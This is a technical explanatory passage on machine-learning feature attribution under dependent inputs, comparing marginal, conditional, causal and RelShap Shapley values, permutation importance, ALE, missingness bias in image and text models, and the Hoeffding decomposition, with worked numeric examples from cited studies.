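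If the model is a GAM, the marginal rule produces no interactions. The rule draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, so learning xᵢ doesn't change the average of any other feature's curve, and the expected output changes only through the curve for xᵢ. The marginal Shapley value is then the height of that curve at xᵢ, provided the curve is centered to average zero over the data. This holds however strongly the features depend on each other, but only when explaining the sum of the curves, such as the log-odds, rather than the probability. When Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM on census data and ran Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's estimation method for arbitrary models, the attributions matched the model's curve almost exactly.

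The conditional rule recovers the curves in general only if the features are independent. For the model f = x₁ above, it gives

f₁ = x₁

f₂ = 0.8x₂

f₁₂ = x₁ − x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 0 = −0.8x₂

The three parts correctly add up to x₁, but the model is additive, and the "interaction" depends only on x₂. It only cancels the effect that x₂ received for predicting x₁, and the Shapley formula assigns half of that correction to x₁. Bordt and von Luxburg find the same thing for the model x₁ + x₂, where a correlation of ρ produces an interaction of −ρ(x₁ + x₂).

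Correlation also affects how to read the common plot of a feature's Shapley values against its own values. When points with the same feature value have different heights, people usually infer an interaction, which is correct for exact marginal values. With conditional values, dependence between inputs can also cause the differences. In the example, the conditional values of x₁ follow a line with a slope of 0.68 instead of 1 and scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.24, and all of the scatter comes from dependence.

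### Should a feature the model ignores get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal rule, which finds the effect of one input by setting it to a chosen value and letting the others vary as they usually do. They distinguish a feature of the real person or object from the number entered into the program. Age and blood pressure may influence each other in the body, but inside the computer the inputs only cause the output. The marginal rule therefore requires only the causal knowledge that the program computes its output from its inputs.

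Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule, then used the marginal rule as an approximation that is exact when features are independent. Other researchers tried to remove the approximation. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) extended Kernel SHAP to dependent features and warned that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They treat deviations from the conditional values as errors. Janzing and colleagues argued in response that the marginal rule was the right definition all along, and that such improvements make SHAP worse.

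The main objection to conditional values is that they can credit a feature the model never uses, as with the 0.4 that x₂ received above. Sundararajan and Najmi's Dummy axiom requires that such a feature get zero. The Shapley formula gives zero to a feature that never changes v, but the conditional v does change when x₂ becomes known. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression in which seven of the ten features had no weight, yet conditional values gave those seven credit. They worry that someone checking a model for fairness would wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

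The credit also depends on which unused features the analyst includes in the explanation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it received credit and the other features received less. In the example above, with the same model and prediction, x₁ has a conditional value of 1 at (1, 1) if it is the only feature included and 0.6 if x₂ is included too.

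Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) reply in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that conditional values measure how far the model depends on the information in a feature, whichever input that information comes through. On this view, credit for an unused feature can be useful, for example when a lender has removed sex from a model but other columns can still act as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues make the same point, though they note that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies. Neither method shows that a model is unfair, because its output could be associated with sex through features the lender has good reasons to use.

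Conditional Shapley values are linear in the model, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each, as long as every explanation lists the same features. This follows because conditional expectations are linear in the function. Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional values violate linearity, but their example compares explanations that list different features. In it, y has an attribution of 22.5 for the model y², 0 for the model x, and 13.25 for the model y² + x. The first two figures come from explanations that list only one feature, and the third comes from an explanation that lists both. If all three explanations list both features, y gets 11.25, 2 and 13.25, which add up correctly.

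Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to take unknown features from a single reference input rather than draw them from the data. For a rejected loan applicant, the reference could have the same age as the applicant. Age would then get no credit, and the explanation would include only things the applicant can change. But the attributions depend on the reference, and sometimes there is no obvious choice.

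### Models that differ only where there are no data

The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on the model's output for cases that never occur. In the discussion of concurvity, two identical features had the curves x + 10 sin x and −10 sin x, which add up to x in every real case. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, marginal values reproduce both curves. Conditional values give each feature x/2, as they would for the model x₁, the model x₂, and every other model that agrees with these on the data.

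Frye and colleagues show that this freedom lets someone hide what a model does. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further, penalizing its response to the input for sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, but the average marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both.

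Off-distribution inputs can also distort explanations when nobody is trying to hide anything. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, the features were all close to 0 or all close to 1. The rest were outliers, in which the first five features were close to one of these values and the other fifteen were close to the other. A tree-based outlier detector classified every case correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the five largest attributions went to the first five features. Marginal explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time with the least noise and two thirds of the time with the most, and conditional explanations were wrong much less often. When the known features are close to 0, the marginal rule fills in the rest from a random case, and about half of those cases have values close to 1, so the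 calculation itself often creates outliers.

A defender of marginal values can answer with Janzing and colleagues' distinction between people and inputs. Running a program on a strange combination of inputs doesn't imply that such a person exists, and two programs that respond differently to it should have different explanations. This seems right for the census example if the question is whether the program reads the column for sex. It is less persuasive for the outlier detector or a large neural network, because training does little to constrain the output far from the data, and few people who ask for an explanation want to know about that output. However, the outlier experiment defines the correct answer by how the data arose, so it tests whether an explanation finds what is unusual about a case, which is closer to the purpose of conditional values.

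### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that both rules are legitimate and that the choice between them depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data".

The first is a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the features to their averages one at a time in that order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For this kind of model the outcome was never in doubt. The marginal value of a feature in a linear function is

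φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the weight and μᵢ is the feature's average. Setting the feature to its average removes exactly this amount from the log-odds, so no ranking can reduce them faster than one by marginal values.

The second example uses gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from each correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional rule also gives credit to correlated genes that the Lasso left out.

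An elastic net is a linear model that tends to spread weight over correlated features. Its marginal values recovered the genes about as well as the Lasso's conditional values, but fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who cares more about the data than about one particular model can therefore also change the model.

Frye and colleagues argue that if a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, then the conditional v(S) is the true probability of the label given the features in S, and the Shapley values describe how informative the features are in the data. This is not guaranteed for an inaccurate model. To test the argument, they predicted whether people had used LSD from their answers to ten yes-or-no questions, most of them about other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions and measured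 how much each question improved accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten questions.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game behind the formula doesn't match what people want from explanations, and advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. In the example of the rejected loan applicant, marginal values describe what would happen if one entry on the form changed and the others stayed the same. But someone who pays off a credit card also changes their total debt and perhaps their credit score, so neither marginal nor conditional values predict the model's output afterwards.

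### Using knowledge of causes

A third group of methods uses knowledge about how the features are related. Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2019. These use the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ always comes first and gets the full 0.8x₂, leaving x₁ − 0.8x₂ for x₁. The values are called asymmetric because they drop the requirement that features with identical contributions get identical shares.

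Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, still average over every order of the features but change the value function. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes the new function in terms of an intervention that spreads through a causal diagram of the features. When someone sets a feature to a value, the features it affects adjust but its causes don't. Janzing and colleagues also use the term "intervention", but theirs changes only the model's input, so no other feature responds.

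For the model f = x₁ and the case (1, 1), the attributions of x₁ and x₂ then depend on why the features are correlated:

| Method | If x₁ causes x₂ | If x₂ causes x₁ | If both have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Asymmetric | 1 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Causal | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |

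The data look the same in all three situations, so an analyst could not determine which column applies from any amount of data on these two features. Asymmetric values require at least a partial causal order. Causal values require a diagram that also separates causation from common causes. Both also require the conditional distributions, which are hard to estimate with many features. Marginal values require only the model and a sample of data. The methods in the table explain a given model's output, while cc-Shapley, the method of Martin and Haufe, explains how informative the features are about the target.

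### Using exact rules

RelShap relies on knowledge that is easier to obtain, namely rules by which some columns of a table determine others. Tables for machine learning often come from databases with such rules. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a loan applicant's age determines their life stage, so everyone aged 35 is "middle". Kernel SHAP ignores this rule and may run the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". For one rejected applicant, it gave life stage the largest attribution, 0.23. RelShap, which fills in unknown features only with values that satisfy the rules, gave life stage zero and ranked age first.

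They work through a case with two features. The first, x₁, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and x₂ is half of x₁, rounded up. The averages are 4.5 and 2.5, and the model is αx₁ + βx₂. Once x₁ is known, RelShap also knows x₂, so

v({1}) = αx₁ + βx₂

If only x₂ is known, the derivation still uses the average of x₁:

v({2}) = 4.5α + βx₂

Putting these into the Shapley formula gives

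φ₁ = α(x₁ − 4.5) + ½β(x₂ − 2.5)

φ₂ = ½β(x₂ − 2.5)

The marginal values are α(x₁ − 4.5) and β(x₂ − 2.5), so RelShap moves half of the credit for x₂ to x₁, which determines it. For the case (8, 4) with α = β = 1, the marginal values are 3.5 and 1.5, and the RelShap values are 4.25 and 0.75.

The derivation uses the rule in only one direction. If x₂ is 4, then x₁ must be 7 or 8, yet the second equation averages over all eight numbers, including combinations that can't occur. Lee and colleagues justify this by assuming that the analyst can't work backwards from x₂. But their general definition of RelShap allows only combinations that satisfy the rules. Applied strictly, that definition would use an average of 7.5 for x₁ and give the conditional values, 2.75 and 2.25. How much credit moves to x₁ therefore depends on how fully the software enforces the rule.

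Lee and colleagues also tested RelShap on a predictor that depends only on age for possible applicants but has an extra term for impossible combinations of age and life stage. Kernel SHAP used such combinations in 31.8% of the feature sets it evaluated, and it ranked life stage above age more often as the extra term grew. A conditional method used them in 4.8%, because its estimated distribution was imperfect. RelShap never used them and always ranked age first. The extra term affects only inputs that RelShap excludes, so the test confirms that the method works as designed but can't show how often real models have this problem.

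RelShap can find rules in the database's design, in the query that produced the table, or in the data. Rules found in a small dataset may be coincidences, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such rules would affect the explanations. The method also makes no adjustment for features that are correlated without an exact rule. For the two features with a correlation of 0.8, its default version gives the marginal values, 1 and 0.

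### What researchers and software do now

Recent papers mostly treat the marginal and conditional rules as answers to different questions. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops confidence intervals for a conditional measure, but says that the choice between the rules "is not a settled matter" and that the marginal rule has a sound causal interpretation. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, likewise say that the allocations differ because the rules have different targets, not because Shapley values fail in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, proposes a ten-item checklist so that studies report choices like this one.

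Which rule people use often depends on their software. Gnasso reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use the marginal rule by default. The shapr package offers many conditional estimators, and xplainfi offers both rules for measuring a feature's contribution to a model's overall performance.

TreeSHAP also has a "path-dependent" option, which estimates the missing information from the trees. In the LSD experiment, Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed the marginal values rather than the conditional ones, with extra credit for the most predictive feature because trees tend to split on that feature first.

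A program's default can therefore differ from a paper's definition. Biccari and colleagues define SHAP by conditional expectations, as Lundberg and Lee did. A reader who runs TreeSHAP with its default settings will get marginal values instead, and when features are correlated, the two values can be as far apart as 0.6 and 1.

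## What goes wrong when one feature is removed and the rest are kept?

Other explanations besides marginal Shapley values also change some features and keep the rest. When features are dependent, this creates off-distribution inputs, which the data would practically never contain. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. If x₁ is 2, then x₂ should be about 1.8, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44. Replacing x₂ with −2, an ordinary value taken from another case, puts it 3.8 below its expected value, or almost nine standard deviations.

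As with marginal Shapley values, the trouble is that training does little to constrain a model's output for such a case.

### Shuffling one column of a table

Permutation importance, one of the methods that credit suppressors, shuffles a feature's column among the cases and reports how much the model's error rises. A partial dependence plot sets the feature to a value x in every case and averages the outputs:

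PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xⱼ = x, other features of case i)

Repeating this for many values of x produces a curve. Both methods are popular largely because they work for any model and require no retraining. But *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

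They measured the damage with a simulation that later work has reused. The ten features lie between 0 and 1, and the target is

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Only x₁ and x₂ can depend on each other. When all features were independent, linear models, neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) all ranked the features in the right order. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient as them, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. More training data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong.

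In a linear model, a feature's permutation importance is on average 2β² times its variance, where β is its coefficient. Correlation with other features doesn't change this, because the model continues in a straight line into regions without data. Forests behave differently in those regions. In an example from Hooker and Mentch, the target is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, so the training cases lie along a diagonal. A decision tree divides the plane into rectangles and predicts the average target in each. The corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high contains almost no cases, so it usually belongs to a rectangle that stretches from one end of the diagonal or the other. Some trees therefore predict a low value in that corner and others a high one, so raising x₂ while x₁ stays low raises the forest's prediction, and shuffling x₂ makes it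 look important.

Neural networks trained on different samples from the same source gave similar outputs along the diagonal but much more varied outputs away from it.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation. Correlation again inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂ in the forest, but in the neural network their importance stayed close to its value for independent features. The error therefore depends on the model as well as on the correlation. The network predicted new cases almost perfectly, so perhaps it had learned something close to the true linear function.

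Even a linear regression can extrapolate badly if it includes products of features. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one to the Boston housing data, which give the typical house price in 506 areas, in thousands of dollars. The model explained about 92% of the variance on test data. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large plots raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the model then did far worse than predicting the average price for every area. When they changed the column only in ways consistent with the other features, the error rose by 0.72.

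SHAP values for the same regression were equally strange. One area had a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, but SHAP attributed 448 to its tax rate. One of the predictions used to calculate this number was about −1,000, or minus a million dollars. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected. A forest's output is an average of target values from the training data, so it can be wrong where there is no training data, but it can't fall outside the range of real prices.

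### Accumulating small changes

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of this by changing a feature only slightly in each case. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, define the curve for x₁ as

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z] dz − constant

where z runs from the lowest value of the feature up to x₁, and the constant makes the curve average zero. The derivative is the model's response to a small change in x₁, and the expectation averages it over cases that really have x₁ = z.

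In practice, the method divides the range of x₁ into intervals with equal numbers of cases. It runs the model twice for each case, with x₁ set to the lower and then the upper end of that case's interval and the other features unchanged. It then averages the differences between the two outputs within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to get the curve.

Because the other features are the same in both runs, their separate effects cancel. If f = x₁ + x₂², every difference equals the width of the interval, so the curve for x₁ is the correct straight line however closely x₂ follows x₁. Apley and Zhu trained 50 neural networks on noisy data from this function, with the two features almost equal. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. The ALE curves were close to the true effects for all 50, but many of the partial dependence curves were useless.

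They also trained a network to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather and the calendar. In the partial dependence plot, predicted rentals keep rising with the "feels like" temperature, even above 40°C. In the ALE plot of the same network, they peak at about 26°C and then fall. The ALE curve is more plausible, though nobody knows the network's "correct" curve. Partial dependence combines a "feels like" temperature of 40°C with the month and actual temperature of every hour in the data, including winter nights.

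ALE also takes less computation. It needs two model runs per case, however many intervals there are, whereas a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50.

A model with an interaction shows that the curves also answer different questions. Let f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of ρ. Apley and Zhu derive the partial dependence and ALE curves for this function, and the conditional mean (the M-plot from the discussion of suppressors) follows from its definition:

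| Curve | Centred result | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | How would the average output change if x₁ had this value in every case? |
| Conditional mean | ρ(x₁² − 1) | What output should we expect for a case that has this value of x₁? |
| ALE | ½ρ(x₁² − 1) | How does the output respond to small changes in x₁, added up over cases that have such values? |

Partial dependence is flat because it multiplies x₁ by the overall average of x₂, which is zero. The conditional mean is ρx₁² because x₂ averages ρx₁ among cases with a given x₁. ALE averages the derivative of f with respect to x₁, which is x₂. This average is ρz at x₁ = z, and integrating it from 0 to x₁ gives ρx₁²/2.

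With ρ = 0.8, going from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 2 raises the conditional mean by 3.2 and the ALE curve by 1.6. In real cases x₂ tends to rise with x₁, and each feature's rise accounts for half of the 3.2. The ALE curve includes only the half that comes from x₁.

All three curves can mislead someone who doesn't know about the interaction. The effect of x₁ is positive for half the cases and negative for the other half, but the flat line makes it look as if x₁ has no effect. The U-shaped curves look like the result of a squared term, which the function doesn't contain. Apley and Zhu advise against interpreting single-feature curves on their own when interactions are strong. They also warn against reading an ALE curve as showing what would happen to one case if x₁ moved across its whole range while the other features stayed fixed, because each part of the curve describes different cases.

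### Changing a feature within the limits of the data

Conditional permutation shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. The version by Borgonovo and colleagues first converts each column to normal scores, which keep the order of the values but follow a bell curve centered at 0. A regression then predicts the feature's score from the other scores. The method shuffles the prediction errors among the cases, adds them back to the predictions, and converts the results to the original units. The new cases have exactly the same joint distribution as the original ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal.

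In the ten-feature simulation, the correct conditional importance of x₁ under the true function falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as its correlation with x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9. The estimates for linear models and neural networks came close to these values, and those for forests varied more. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ has a lower conditional importance than x₇ (about 0.04), although the coefficient of x₁ is twice as large. This is because conditional importance measures what the model would lose without the information that only x₁ carries, and most of the information in x₁ is also in x₂.

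The method can fail without warning when the dependence has a different shape. Suppose x₂ = x₁², with x₁ spread symmetrically around zero. If x₂ is 4, x₁ must be 2 or −2. The best prediction of x₁ from x₂ is zero, so the prediction error is x₁ itself, and shuffling the errors is the same as shuffling x₁ freely.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tested knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features designed to preserve their dependence. In theory, knockoffs and conditional permutation estimate the same importance if the Gaussian copula is right. But for the zoning column in the Boston regression, knockoffs gave 54 and conditional permutation gave 0.72, a 75-fold difference for the same model, so the estimate also depends on how the replacement values are generated.

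Importance scores can also be based on ALE's small steps. Despite the correlation, one version gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, in line with their coefficients. Another version ranked the features wrongly, and the scores depend on the choice of intervals.

Retraining the model without the feature avoids strange inputs, since every model runs only on the kind of data it learned from. Hooker and Mentch found that this ranks features in about the same order as conditional permutation. On the bicycle data, temperature ranked high in a forest's ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and then retrained the forest. The retrained forest could still use the "feels like" temperature instead.

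*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example that combines this overlap with an interaction. The target is the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise, and a third feature, Q, has a correlation of ρ with Z. None of the three predicts the target alone. Given the other two, Z adds 1 − ρ², W adds 1 and Q adds nothing. With ρ = 0.9, Z appears about a fifth as important as W, even though both enter the product in the same way.

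Retraining for every feature takes a lot of computation, and the results describe a collection of models instead of the one in use. For tables, the amount of computation needed is falling. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen study tabular foundation models, which take labelled cases as part of their input and make predictions without training on the new table, so leaving a feature out only requires deleting a column from the input. In simulations, these models were generally as good as boosted trees at recovering the true importance of features, and often better.

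### Drawing several missing features at once

SHAP removes many combinations of features, so its conditional version requires a way to draw any set of unknown features given any set of known ones. With ten features, there are 1,022 combinations in which some features are known and others aren't. The main approaches, several of which the shapr package offers, are:

| Sampler | How it fills in the unknown features | Main drawback |
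|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Treats the features as jointly normal and uses a standard formula | Wrong for skewed features or curved relationships |
| Gaussian copula | Applies the same formula to normal scores | Allows skewed features, but still assumes linear relationships between the scores |
| Vine copula | Combines flexible models of pairs of features | The work per draw grows with the square of the number of features |
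| Decision trees | Draws from training cases in the same leaf of a tree | Typically requires a tree for every set of known features |
| Neural network | Trains one network to fill in randomly hidden features | Takes more data, training and tuning |

When x₂ = x₁², both Gaussian methods find no correlation and fill in each feature as if it were independent of the other. Their "conditional" attributions are therefore the same as the marginal ones.

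Gnasso proves that the error a poor sampler causes in a conditional importance score is at most a constant times √KL, where KL measures how far the best distribution the sampler can represent is from the true one. Halving this limit requires cutting KL to a quarter. If the sampler can't represent the true dependence, more data won't remove the error and will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

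In one of Gnasso's simulations with 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. Sampling from a fitted Gaussian copula did as well as sampling from the true distribution, but this was an easy test because the features were normal and independent.

Gnasso's score uses the squared difference between the model's output and its average output over the draws. Random noise in that average makes the square too large by the variance of the output divided by the number of draws, so the bias is larger when there are fewer draws. Gnasso removes it by splitting the draws in half, calculating the difference for each half, and multiplying the two differences. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it cancels on average.

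Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) show in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that, even with a perfect sampler, attributions from conditional removal may change faster between similar cases than those from marginal removal or fixed replacement values. Suppose a model's output lies between −B and B and changes by at most L per unit change in the input. When some features are removed, this limit is still L for marginal removal and fixed values, but it is L + 2BM for conditional removal, where M measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features shifts with the known ones. For two standard normal features, their formula gives an M of 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 5.0 at 0.99. These are upper limits, so the typical change may be much smaller.

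### Blank patches and masked words

For images and text, most methods use cruder replacements. They cover part of a photograph with black, grey, noise or a blurred copy of that part, and they delete a word or replace it with a mask token. None of these replacements is neutral. For example, a grey square adds sharp edges that weren't in the photograph, and blurring keeps the broad colours, so some of the evidence remains.

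Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", evidently because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were mostly unrelated to the original label, even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

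A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so it can run with some of them left out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the predictions usually stayed the same or changed to a related label. This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so the result can't be attributed to the architecture alone. The gaps can still carry information because each remaining patch comes with its position, so removing a dog-shaped region leaves a gap with the dog's outline.

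The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different replacement colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. Explanations made with different colours agreed barely more than random ones would. The transformer needs no replacement colour because patches can simply be left out of its input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe an extreme case for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token alone. No training example for this task contained that token, so the comparison depends largely on things like the random starting weights.

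Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found similar distortions in medical models for images, text and tables. One transformer detected a brain tumour in a scan, and still did when only part of the relevant region was visible. But blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still in view. An explanation based on such outputs could credit empty background with helping to detect the tumour.

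### Tests that use the same replacements

Deletion tests such as pixel flipping remove the features with the highest attributions and measure how quickly the prediction changes. Insertion tests start from a blank input and put those features back. For text, Hase and colleagues study two measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept. A good explanation has a large fall on the first measure and a small fall on the second.

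These tests have the same bias because they use the same unrealistic inputs. Jain and colleagues showed this by giving the deletion test four explanations of the same ResNet predictions. One was the LIME explanation of the ResNet itself, one came from an identical network trained with a different random seed, one from the vision transformer, and one was random. Removing the top patches changed the predictions at about the same rate in all four cases, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

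When they repeated the test on the transformer by leaving patches out, the transformer's own explanation did best, followed by the explanation from an otherwise identical transformer trained with another seed. The explanations and the test removed patches in the same way, which may have helped, but the test could now distinguish between the explanations.

Hase and colleagues object to deletion tests because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. The model's outputs for the unfamiliar inputs these tests create also depend on the random seed and the designer's settings, so the explanation, or the test score, means something different from what people take it to mean. They are not convinced by the common complaint that deletion tests mix two causes of a changed prediction, the loss of information and the strangeness of the input. For a single trained model,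 they argue, there is nothing to separate, because replacing the features changed the output.

The ROAR benchmark ("remove and retrain") removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Retraining ensures that the network has trained on images like those it is tested on, but it means the benchmark tests new networks instead of the original one. Accuracy may also barely fall even when the explanation is correct, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

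### Filling the gap with plausible content

A generative model can fill a hole in a photograph with realistic content based on the surrounding pixels, instead of leaving a black square. This is the image version of a conditional sampler. Sridhar and colleagues note that such methods are complex and can introduce artefacts of their own.

A very good generator creates a different problem. If we cover a dog's snout, the ears, fur and body are still visible, so the generator will probably draw another snout. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the snout gets an attribution close to zero. The same can happen when we cover only the ears or only the body, so that no part of the dog seems to matter. Similarly, x₁ and x₂ in the ten-feature simulation could each stand in for the other.

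Removing many regions at once, as LIME and SHAP do, makes it harder for the generator to restore the evidence. But once little of the dog remains, the output depends on what the generator tends to draw when the picture is ambiguous. A generator trained mostly on photographs of dogs would restore the dog more often than one trained on photographs of many kinds of animals.

For text, a language model can suggest words for the gap, and the explanation can average the classifier's output over them:

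v = Σ_w p(w | remaining words) × f(text with w in the gap)

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was terrible" a 5% probability of being positive, and would output 95% with any favourable word in place of "terrible" and 5% with any unfavourable one. If the language model that proposes replacements gives favourable words a total probability of 60%, the classifier's average output is 59%, and the attribution of "terrible" is 5 − 59 = −54 percentage points. A language model trained on complaints might give favourable words only 20%. The average would then be 23% and the attribution −18 points, although the classifier and the sentence are the same.

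The replacement can also restore the evidence that was removed, as happens with images. In "The film was terrible and I hated it", the remaining words make another unfavourable word a very likely replacement for "terrible", so "terrible" would get little credit. That is reasonable if we want to know what the word adds to the rest of the sentence, but not if we want to know whether the classifier responds to it. Each suggested word also requires another run of the classifier.

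### Training on incomplete inputs

Another remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. They report that this made text classifiers much more robust to missing words and was far more effective than choosing a better replacement for those words. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Jain and colleagues similarly found that training a ResNet with half of the patches removed at random reduced its missingness bias, while a transformer that left patches out behaved much the same with or without such training.

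This approach doesn't need a separate model to fill the gaps, but it still conditions on the words that remain, because the probability of the label given those words is the prediction that minimises the training loss. A word whose information appears elsewhere in the text will again get little credit. The explanation also describes the newly trained model, so it is useful to people who will use that model, but not to those who want to explain one already in use.

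Training on incomplete inputs may also work less well for some models than for others. Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often a model predicts each label on complete and incomplete inputs, using a divergence that is zero if the frequencies are the same. After this training, the divergence was at most 0.03 for their image and table models, but 0.15 and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 on two sets of medical questions. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, has built-in support for missing values, but using it increased the bias on two of the three medical tables.

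Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output scores. It multiplies the scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. The matrix and constants are chosen to make the corrected prediction for an incomplete input match the original prediction for the complete one. With two labels, this requires fitting six numbers. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each proportion of missing features. MCal didn't lower accuracy on complete inputs, and it often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining did best on the brain scans.

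However, a low score on this measure doesn't show that the individual predictions are right, since a model could get the overall frequencies right by guessing at random. A good model can also get a high score. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour. With every pixel hidden, the model's best guess is "tumour" for every scan, so the share of tumour predictions rises from 60% to 100%. The measured bias would be 0.51, three times the highest retraining figure above.

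## Can main effects and interactions be separated when inputs are dependent?

An attribution combines a feature's own effect with its share of every interaction it takes part in. Functional ANOVA, also called the Hoeffding decomposition, keeps them apart by writing a function as a constant plus one term for every set of features:

f(x) = f∅ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The one-feature terms are the main effects, and the terms for larger sets are the interactions. The split needs rules because many different sets of terms add up to the same function. For example, x₁ AND x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ OR x₂), so the same function can be read as a single positive interaction or as two positive main effects and a negative interaction. Simple rules make the split unique when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, the rules have to be weaker, and the result depends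 on the data as well as on the function.

### Independent features

Hoeffding published the original version in 1948. The constant is the average output. The term for any other set S is

f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − Σ f_T(x_T)

where the sum runs over all smaller sets T contained in S, including the empty one. Each term is whatever the features in S tell us about the output beyond what fewer of them already did.

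For the AND of two independent features that are each 1 half the time, this gives 1/4 + s₁/4 + s₂/4 + s₁s₂/4, the same expansion as before. Every term except the constant has mean zero, and any two terms are uncorrelated, or orthogonal, so the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the terms. The interaction term accounts for a third of that variance, which is the share the best additive fit missed.

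### Counting an effect twice

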